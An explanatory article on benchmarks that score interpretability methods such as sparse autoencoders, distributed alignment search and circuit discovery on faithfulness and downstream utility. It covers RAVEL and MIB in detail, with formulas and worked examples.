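# Benchmarks that score interpretability methods on both faithfulness and downstream utility

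## What counts as faithful and what counts as useful

Interpretability is the study of what machine-learning models learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose how a neural network learns, but what it learns is spread over millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. For a long time researchers examined these networks by hand, one artificial neuron at a time, and more systematic methods came later. From about 2016 many groups trained small classifiers on the internal states of networks, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied a technique called the sparse autoencoder to models with billions of parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

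Interpretability methods have multiplied faster than ways of comparing them. The inventors of a new method often test it against older ones on measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace this practice with a benchmark, which fixes the models, tasks and scoring beforehand so that every method faces the same test. Benchmarks for interpretability score two properties. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Utility is how well a method performs a task that someone wants done apart from the explanation itself, such as finding every passage that mentions a given topic. Utility is usually easier to check, so it would be convenient if more useful methods were also more faithful. Whether they are is an empirical question, and answering it requires more precise definitions of both terms.

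### Activations and what researchers do with them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama2-7B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. When that model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the activation at the end of the word "Paris" probably encodes the city's continent, country and language, with no obvious division between them.

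A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property. For example, one could collect the activations for a thousand city names, label each city as European or not, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier succeeds on new cities, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation during a run and observe how the output changes. The crudest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. A more careful kind is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two cities. The model first reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the experimenter records part of the activation at "Tokyo". The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of", and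 the experimenter copies the recorded part over the matching part at "Paris". If the model now answers "Asia", that part carries information about the continent. Unlike zeros or random noise, the copied values are ones the model produces on some input.

Steering instead uses the same access to change what the model writes. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. In the simplest method, difference-in-means, the experimenter averages the activations over texts about the bridge and subtracts the average over texts about other things. The experimenter then multiplies the resulting direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations while the model answers an unrelated question. If steering works, the answer mentions the bridge.

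A circuit is a claim about which parts of a model perform a task. For example, even small models continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit for this task includes the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and connections thought to produce the answer, and leaves out the rest of the network.

### The sparse autoencoder

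On the standard view, a single neuron takes part in representing several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one gives a muddled picture. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent strengths $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

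$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$W_E$ and $W_D$ are matrices, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are vectors, and training sets all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many latents are simply off for any one token. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction in activation space. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents, four for every number in the original activation. Training minimises the loss

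$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. The sum is a proxy for L0, the average number of latents active per token, which researchers care about but cannot easily minimise directly.

No term in this loss measures whether a latent means anything or whether the model uses it. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so SAE training has to rely on error and sparsity as proxies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these proxies can fail, since an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, by keeping a separate latent for each activation.

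Intervening through an SAE also takes some care. An experimenter who edits the latents from $h$ to $h'$ and puts the decoded result back into the model changes two things at once, because the decoded result also lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the missing part in place:

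$$x' = x + W_D(h' - h)$$

An SAE is a featurizer, a function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. Principal component analysis is another featurizer, whose coordinates are the directions along which activations vary most. With either, the researcher must still identify which coordinates belong to which concept, for instance by training a mask that selects them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that combines both steps by learning the directions whose interchange best reproduces the effect of changing a chosen variable.

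### Three measures that share the name

Reconstruction fidelity measures how much worse a model predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The loss with the activation set to zero marks the bottom of the scale. With invented numbers, if the prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE's output and 10.0 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 6.8 of a possible 7.0, or about 97 percent. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as measuring how faithfully the SAE preserves the model's behaviour. The measure treats the SAE's output as a whole, so it does not depend on whether the individual latents are interpretable.

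Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside the proposed circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit alone shows the same preference as the whole network, and 0 means it does no better than a network with every component ablated. The whole network trivially scores 1, so the score means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues also call the term overloaded, because some researchers want only the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component with an effect, including those that hurt, so they can disagree about whether a circuit is good.

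Interchange intervention accuracy compares the model with a hand-written algorithm. Mueller and colleagues use two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one, and that certain features of an activation hold the carry. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. In the algorithm, setting the carry for 17 + 25 to its value for 30 + 47 changes the answer from 42 to 32. The experimenter then runs the network on 17 + 25, but replaces the features thought to hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also outputs 32, the pair counts as a match, and the accuracy is the share of pairs that match. Unlike the other two measures, this one tests a claim about what the features represent.

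A good result on one of these comparisons does not imply a good result on another. An SAE can reproduce activations almost exactly and still have no latent for the carry. A circuit can recover the full behaviour even if nobody knows what any of its heads computes. A single paper can also use more than one sense of faithfulness. Huang and colleagues test methods with interchange interventions, but they also describe an SAE with a larger reconstruction error as less faithful.

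### Why a good description of a latent is something else

SAE researchers often report a fourth number, the autointerpretability score. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of the latent. A language-model judge then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

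The score tests a sentence describing when a latent fires. It doesn't depend on how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and no one changes the latent to see how the model's output responds. A latent could fire exactly as described and still have no effect on the output.

The inputs that activate a feature can also differ in content from the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but pushes the model toward the vocabulary of war when amplified. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. The paper therefore tests descriptions on outputs as well as inputs. In the output test, the model continues an open prompt such as "I think" while the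 experimenter amplifies either the described feature or one of two random ones, and a judge must pick the texts that fit the description. Descriptions written from activating passages generally did better than output-based ones at predicting inputs and worse on the output test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simpler example, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

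So the score is not one of the three measures of faithfulness. It is still worth having, because a wrong label on a latent will mislead anyone who relies on it.

### Why faithfulness remains incompletely specified

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega give reasons to think that no single definition of faithfulness is enough. They study an older family of explanations, which point to the parts of an input that mattered for a prediction, and show that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

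Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even when both are measured correctly. Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb acting and not a bad script" a score of 0.95 for being positive. One explanation selects the word "superb", and another selects "not". Sufficiency measures how well the score holds up when only the selected word is kept. If the score is 0.93 with "superb" alone and 0.30 with "not" alone, "superb" ranks higher. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score drops when the selected word is deleted. If deleting "superb" leaves "not a bad script" and a score of 0.85, while deleting "not" leaves "a bad script" and a score of 0.60, then "not" ranks higher.

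Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common form and find that they differ in which comparisons they make, what response they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified relation. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a highlighted word does not make one. It might mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction". Only how someone uses the explanation can settle which claim is meant, and the paper works through the example of the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse credit.

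Their formal argument covers criteria that vary a model's inputs and excludes tests that intervene on the model itself, so it does not automatically extend to SAEs and circuits. The diagnosis still seems to fit them, perhaps better. Using an SAE implies that it can stand in for the activation, proposing a circuit implies that its components are enough, and aligning a feature implies that it is, for example, the carry in an addition. Comparing methods is also harder in practice than with highlighted words. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both score the same highlighted words, so we can see when they disagree. Reconstruction fidelity can't be used to score a circuit, and a ranking of methods by "faithfulness" depends heavily on which objects the benchmark admits.

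### What counts as useful

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They also expect the result to beat standard alternatives, such as prompting (asking the model in words) and finetuning (training it further on examples). A probe that detects harmful requests has little utility by this standard if another model, given a plain instruction, detects them better.

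Benchmark scores fall short of this definition because nobody makes decisions based on them. They measure performance on stand-in tasks: recognising a concept in text, steering a model toward it, or removing a body of knowledge. Utility also can only be judged for a stated task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that encode which language a text is in. Someone who wants the model to answer in Italian will strengthen these features, while someone building a cross-language search engine will delete them.

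Researchers disagree about how utility bears on faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues hold that when a finding works in practice, it is better supported as a finding about the model and less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism fails, and that the definitions of faithfulness and utility do not imply that the two will agree. Both views can be right, because utility can be weak evidence of faithfulness. How weak depends on how often the two kinds of score favour the same methods.

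### Steering and disentanglement fall in between

Some scores are hard to classify as measuring either faithfulness or utility. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, describe concept detection and steering as two axes of utility, but also say that steering, unlike detection, assesses causal efficacy. Steering succeeds only if the direction affects the output, which is part of what a faithful account of that direction should predict. People also value steering for its own sake.

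Disentanglement, the degree to which one concept can change without others changing, can also count as either faithfulness or utility. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to test whether a method has isolated the model's own representation of a concept, such as the country a city is in. An engineer correcting one fact in a model needs to leave related facts unchanged too, but may not care how the model normally stores the fact.

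Success at either task shows that an intervention can produce an effect, but not that the model ordinarily produces the effect that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be reproduced with an activation of just two numbers, $(a, b)$. On ordinary inputs, $a$ is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and $b$ is always 0. The output depends on $b$, but nothing later in the network depends on $a$. An interchange along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, from an input with the concept, $(1, 0)$, into one without it, $(-1, 0)$, gives $(0, 1)$. This changes $b$ from 0 to 1, which changes the output through a route that the model never uses on its own.

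Interchange interventions are still better evidence than steering because they use values from real runs, even when the combination of values is new, as it is here. Steering adds a direction at whatever strength the experimenter finds most effective. It seems reasonable to place disentanglement nearer to faithfulness and steering nearer to utility, and to treat neither as purely one or the other.

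### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of methods by faithfulness matches their ranking by utility. It ranges from −1, when the orders are exactly reversed, to 1, when they are identical. For some scores, lower is better, so both rankings must put the best method first.

Suppose four invented methods A, B, C and D rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on faithfulness and 3, 1, 2, 4 on utility. Spearman's rho uses the difference $d_i$ between each method's two ranks. For $n$ methods without ties,

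$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The differences are −2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With $n = 4$ the denominator is 60, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of methods. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same method first, and discordant otherwise. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, again without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

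Four methods make six pairs. Ranking them by utility instead of faithfulness reverses two pairs (A and B, A and C) and leaves the other four in order, so $\tau = (4 - 2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Rho squares the differences in rank, so it gives more weight to a method that moves far, while tau weights every reversed pair equally.

Either number should be interpreted with caution when the list is short. Four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those rankings give a rho of 0.8 or more against a fixed ranking, so a random ranking would reach that value one time in six.

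### The four main suites

The four suites below use models with at most nine billion parameters. The models are all open-weight because most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations. MIB has no utility score, and RAVEL and AxBench do not score faithfulness and utility fully separately. SAEBench scores the two separately, but it compares only SAEs with one another.

| Suite | Date | Methods compared | Models | Faithfulness score | Utility score |
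|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, by Huang and colleagues | February 2024 | Principal components, SAE, adversarial probe, learned masks, DAS | Llama2-7B | Disentanglement, measured by interchange interventions | None separate; disentanglement can be an end in itself |
| AxBench, by Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Prompting, finetuning, SAEs, probes, difference-in-means and other learned directions | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, instruction-tuned | None separate; steering is a partial causal test | Concept detection; steering |
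| SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues | March 2025 | Over 200 SAEs of seven designs, plus published SAEs | Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction fidelity | Concept detection with a few latents, removal of knowledge, removal of a spurious cue; disentanglement in between |
| MIB, by Mueller and colleagues | April 2025 | For circuits: activation patching, fast approximations to it, learned masks. For variables: principal components, SAEs, learned masks, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small | Circuit faithfulness; interchange intervention accuracy | None |

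## RAVEL and the test of changing one attribute at a time

Huang and colleagues released RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) in February 2024, making it the earliest of the four suites. An entity such as Paris has many attributes, and RAVEL tests whether a method can change one of them without changing the others. Newer methods have since beaten the original top score, and most later work uses newer models. The original methods still rank in roughly the same order, with DAS and its variants first and PCA (principal component analysis) and SAEs well behind.

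### Entities, attributes and held-out splits

The dataset has five types of entity and 23 attributes.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
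| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Some prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", elicit an attribute. Others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention an entity. Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, each with half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test. One split holds out entities, so a method that has learned a "country" feature is tested on cities it has not seen. The other holds out prompt templates and keeps the entities the same.

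The main experiments are limited to 2,800 entities that Llama2-7B answers prompts about accurately. The model gets between 94 and 97 percent of these prompts right, depending on the entity type, so a wrong answer after an intervention is usually caused by the intervention.

### Moving Paris to Japan

Suppose a method is used to select directions in the activation that are meant to encode a city's country. While the model reads "Paris is in the country of", the experimenter performs an interchange intervention at the last token of "Paris", replacing the values along those directions with Tokyo's and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model now continues with "Japan", the directions encode the city's country.

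Next, the experimenter makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the directions encode the language as well as the country.

RAVEL also requires the edited Paris to stay in Europe, even though its new country, Japan, is in Asia. If a model derives a city's continent from its country after the point of the edit, even a perfect country feature will lose points because the edit also changes the continent.

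### Cause, isolation and their average

Let $A$ be the attribute to change, $E$ the entity in the prompt (Paris) and $E'$ the entity that supplies the new values (Tokyo). $A_E$ is the correct value of $A$ for $E$, and $\hat{y}_A$ is the model's answer to a question about $A$ after the intervention. The cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to the new value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P(\hat{y}_A = A_{E'})$$

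The isolation score is the share of answers about the other attributes that stay correct for the original entity, averaged over those attributes. With $n$ attributes in all,

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} P(\hat{y}_{A^*} = A^*_E)$$

The disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right]$$

The cause and isolation scores can differ widely. On held-out cities, the SAE latents chosen for language had an isolation score of 91.8 percent and a cause score of 5.0, which average to 48.4. They left the other attributes alone because they had very little effect at all. DAS had the opposite problem with country, changing it 83.8 percent of the time but scoring only 30.1 on isolation.

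The useful part of the scale starts near 50, because an intervention with no effect would get nearly full marks for isolation and almost none for cause. The starting point is somewhat higher for an attribute like continent, where two cities often share a value.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods. For PCA and the SAE, which learn their features without labels, they trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute and kept the features it relied on. The adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal leaves a classifier unable to predict the attribute. The learned mask (differential binary masking) selects individual neurons, here meaning single entries of the activation, while DAS learns new directions. Both train on interventions, with the desired answers as labels. The table gives the average disentangle score over the five entity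 types, in percent.

| Method | Labels used | Held-out entities | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Attribute values, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Attribute values, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned mask | Answers after intervention | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | Answers after intervention | 53.7 | 53.9 |
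| DAS | Answers after intervention | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Answers after intervention | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues note that methods with more supervision scored higher. But PCA and the SAE also scored below the roughly 50 that an intervention with no effect would get. PCA did about as badly as replacing the whole activation, and for most attributes its best setting copied the most components. The SAE scored higher than PCA mainly because it changed less.

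The probe results show that being able to read an attribute from activations can mean little. Linear classifiers predicted almost every attribute perfectly from activations when the entities were familiar and only the prompts were new, but the adversarial probe's directions scored only 50.9 under the same conditions. This may be partly because a classifier can memorise a few hundred familiar entities. On unseen cities, accuracy was 78 percent for country and 13 percent for longitude.

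### What multi-task DAS changes

DAS learns a matrix $W$ whose rows are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. If $x$ is the activation for Paris and $x'$ the one for Tokyo, the intervention is

$$x_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,x + W^\top W\,x'$$

The first term keeps the part of Paris's representation that lies outside the chosen directions, and the second adds Tokyo's values along them. Ordinary DAS adjusts $W$ to make "Japan" a more likely answer to the country question. Its training doesn't penalize changing the language and continent too.

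Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, adds a penalty for that. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}(A^*)$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The desired answer is Tokyo's value for the target attribute and Paris's value for every other attribute. The benchmark scores these same two things, so it is unsurprising that multi-task DAS came first.

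Multi-task DAS won because its gain in isolation outweighed its loss in cause. On held-out cities, the cause score fell from 73.0 to 57.1 while the isolation score rose from 51.3 to 89.8. The trade-off was worse for verbs. For the past tense of held-out verbs, isolation rose from 11.9 to 88.4 but cause fell from 92.0 to 1.2, and across all verb attributes multi-task DAS scored slightly below plain DAS. Perhaps the model has no separate past-tense feature, since the past tense and the other forms of a verb all depend on its spelling.

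Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. Because the methods have different training objectives, this shared difficulty suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B's representations. The Paris example, which changes the country and keeps the language, is therefore one of the harder cases in the benchmark.

### Public SAEs on GPT-2 small

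Huang and colleagues trained their own SAE for each entity type, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the poor SAE score could have been specific to the SAEs they trained. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four SAEs published by other groups. They made the task easy by using one pair of attributes (country and continent), 40 cities with single-token names, and the same cities in training and test. For each SAE, they trained a mask to select latents. They also trained a mask over the model's own neurons as a baseline and used DAS as an upper reference point.

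DAS scored about 95 percent and neurons about 70. Only one SAE, from OpenAI, scored about as well as neurons. At layer 1, with country as the target, it scored 73 against 71 for neurons, while the other three SAEs scored between 43 and 59. Some of the SAEs' shortfall came from reconstruction error, before any latent was changed. GPT-2 small answered 95 percent of the prompts correctly when the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, but only about half with the reconstruction from one of the other SAEs.

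The neuron baseline is itself weak. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89 percent of the neurons, and the continent stayed the same less than half the time. To change the continent, it copied only 12 percent. This preserved the country but changed the continent less than half the time. DAS shows that separate directions for the two attributes exist at that layer, but these SAEs did not find them.

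Karvonen and colleagues have since adapted RAVEL to compare SAEs with one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to random SAEs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined the noise in such scores.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses multi-task DAS to isolate the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, but the method no longer has the top score. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to copy between, and constructs the directions to copy. On Llama3-8B, this raised the average disentangle score from 76.0 to 84.7, using about 2.4 times the training compute.

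Sun and colleagues worry that such a flexible method could pass the test by injecting information into the model instead of finding what is already there. For example, the second network could check which attribute the prompt asks about and intervene only when it matches the target. They blocked this shortcut by hiding that part of the prompt. However, for city names of three tokens, the best version usually read from the last token of one name and wrote to the second-to-last token of the other. If a location holds the country, the method should read from and write to the same place. A version built to treat the two sides alike averaged only 76.9, though most of the loss came from verbs and it did slightly better on cities. The method does improve the benchmark score, but this is weaker evidence about where the model stores these attributes.

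MIB includes a smaller version of RAVEL with three city attributes. Half of its prompts are about the attribute being changed, so its single accuracy figure works much like the disentangle score. Mueller and colleagues tested DAS, the learned mask, PCA and SAEs, and two papers from 2026 added to the comparison. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few local directions, all learned without labels. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) learns directions much as DAS does, but takes the target answers from the unedited model instead of an answer key. It also scores random directions. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy at its best layer.

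| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| PCA with mask | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE with mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons with mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Regions with mask (Shafran and colleagues) | 86 | 60 | 64 | 82 | 63 | 67 |
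| Directions without an answer key (Muratore and Mathis) | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

SAE features beat random directions by about ten points on continent but by six points or fewer on country and language, and they tie with random directions on language in Llama. Even DAS leads random directions by only 13 to 23 points.

Shafran and colleagues' result matters more for the argument about supervision. Their regions beat SAE features on all six tasks and neurons on five, and roughly matched DAS on continent. They scored their own method on the validation split and took the other scores from MIB, so a gap of a point or two means little. Their lead over SAEs is too large for this difference in scoring to explain, and it shows that a method that learns features without labels can score well above SAEs.

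### What a RAVEL score leaves open

RAVEL tests only attributes that researchers chose in advance, on entities whose attributes the model already predicts well. It therefore can't show whether a method would find a concept that nobody had listed, and finding such concepts is much of the appeal of learning features without labels.

RAVEL also favours methods trained on the attributes it lists. Mueller and colleagues therefore call the success of DAS unsurprising and treat it as a ceiling for unsupervised methods. MIB's version compares PCA, SAEs, regions and neurons more fairly because all four get the same kind of mask training. SAE features generally do no better than neurons in that comparison, which is harder to explain by a lack of labels.

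A method can score low because the model has no separate representations of two attributes at the place where the experimenter intervenes. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each entity's name, and the model may spread an attribute over several tokens. A high score also doesn't prove that a method has found the feature the model uses. Muratore and Mathis point out that more than one set of directions can pass an interchange test, and that some may change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the attribute, as in the two-number example from Makelov and colleagues.

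## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for circuits and causal variables

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that includes a version of RAVEL, has two tracks. One tests claims that a certain circuit in a language model performs a task, and the other tests claims that certain features of an activation hold one variable of an algorithm. Both tracks score how well a method locates causes inside the model. MIB has no separate practical task, so it measures faithfulness but not downstream utility.

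### Tasks and paired inputs

Both tracks use four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them, indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic, heavily. Mueller and colleagues added two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had looked for the mechanisms models use to answer them. MCQA (multiple-choice question answering) states the answer in the prompt, so it tests only whether a model can handle the format. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) contains grade-school science questions. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

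| Task | Example | One counterfactual | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary and John go to the store, and John gives an apple to (Mary) | Bob gives the apple instead (no right answer) | 71 | 83 | 99 | 92 |
| Addition | 27 + 64 (91) | 42 + 29 (71) | 96 | 65 | 37 | 0 |
| Subtraction | The same format | Other operands | 88 | 43 | 29 | 10 |
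| MCQA | Salmon is pink; what colour is it? (option D) | Options E, Z, F and L, with pink at F | 92 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| ARC, easy set | How does a tiger get stripes? (option D, from its parents) | The same options in another order (B) | 93 | 79 | 73 | 3 |
| ARC, challenge set | Harder questions in the same format | Options in another order | 79 | 59 | 58 | 3 |

The circuit track covers only eleven pairings of model and task, since it makes little sense to look for the mechanism of a task that a model can't do. GPT-2 Small is included only for IOI. Llama's 71 percent on IOI understates its ability, because it always ranks the right name highest when only the candidate names count as answers.

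Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement values for interventions. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task, so two methods tested with different counterfactuals would in effect be looking for different mechanisms. For example, if the counterfactual for the salmon question changes only the letters and order of the options, any component that responds only to the fact that salmon is pink has much the same activation on both inputs. Replacing its activation with the counterfactual value then barely changes the model's output, and a good circuit can leave the component out.

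MIB also has a private test set. Researchers upload their circuits or features, and the organisers' server scores them on it. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which should reveal whether a method works only for the names it was trained on.

### Scoring circuits across sizes

The circuit track starts from circuit faithfulness, which it defines as a ratio. Let $m$ be the gap between the scores, or logits, that the model gives to the original answer and to the counterfactual's answer. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$,

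$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the gap after ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the gap after ablating everything. The whole network scores 1, and a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push the network toward the wrong answer.

Most methods give each edge (a connection between two components) an importance score, and the researcher decides how many edges to keep. A comparison at one size would depend on that decision. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. With $k$ as the share of edges kept, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

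$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Suppose two invented methods, A and B, produce these values of $f$:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two end values. For A's CPR, the four areas are 0.05, 0.12, 0.39 and 0.55, for a total of 1.11. For its CMD, the distances from 1 are 1, 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which give areas of 0.05, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.05, for a total of 0.21. Method B has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05, so A scores better on CPR and B on CMD.

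Both verdicts are reasonable. CPR suits someone who wants the components that help the model do the task, and A has found a set that does the task better than the whole model. CMD seems the better choice for judging whether a circuit is an accurate account of the model, because it is meant for explaining what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

The areas also depend on the scale used for circuit size. Half of each score comes from the interval between 50 and 100 percent of the edges, while the seven smallest circuits, which a person might hope to understand, together account for a tenth. A method whose circuits recover none of the model's performance until every edge is included still gets a CPR of 0.25 from the upper interval. Random circuits score between 0.25 and 0.32.

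To compare circuits made of different parts, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges. Keeping one of the 64 numbers in a component's output counts as keeping 1/64 of those edges.

### Estimating the effect of an edge

Exact edge patching scores each edge directly by replacing its activation with the counterfactual value, running the model and recording the change in $m$. This takes one run per edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, so they have exact results only for small models.

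Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from a few runs. If $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the original and counterfactual inputs, and $a_v$ is the input to component $v$, the estimated effect of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The derivative is the slope of $m$ at the original input. The estimate is exact if $m$ changes linearly, but poor if the slope varies. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers $m$ by 1, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is $4 \times 0 = 0$.

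Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. The slopes at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0 are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. The estimate becomes $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, close to the true effect of 1. Mueller and colleagues use five steps and test two versions. EAP-IG-activations interpolates between the two activations separately at each layer. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates only between the two input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and runs the network from there, so it needs much less compute.

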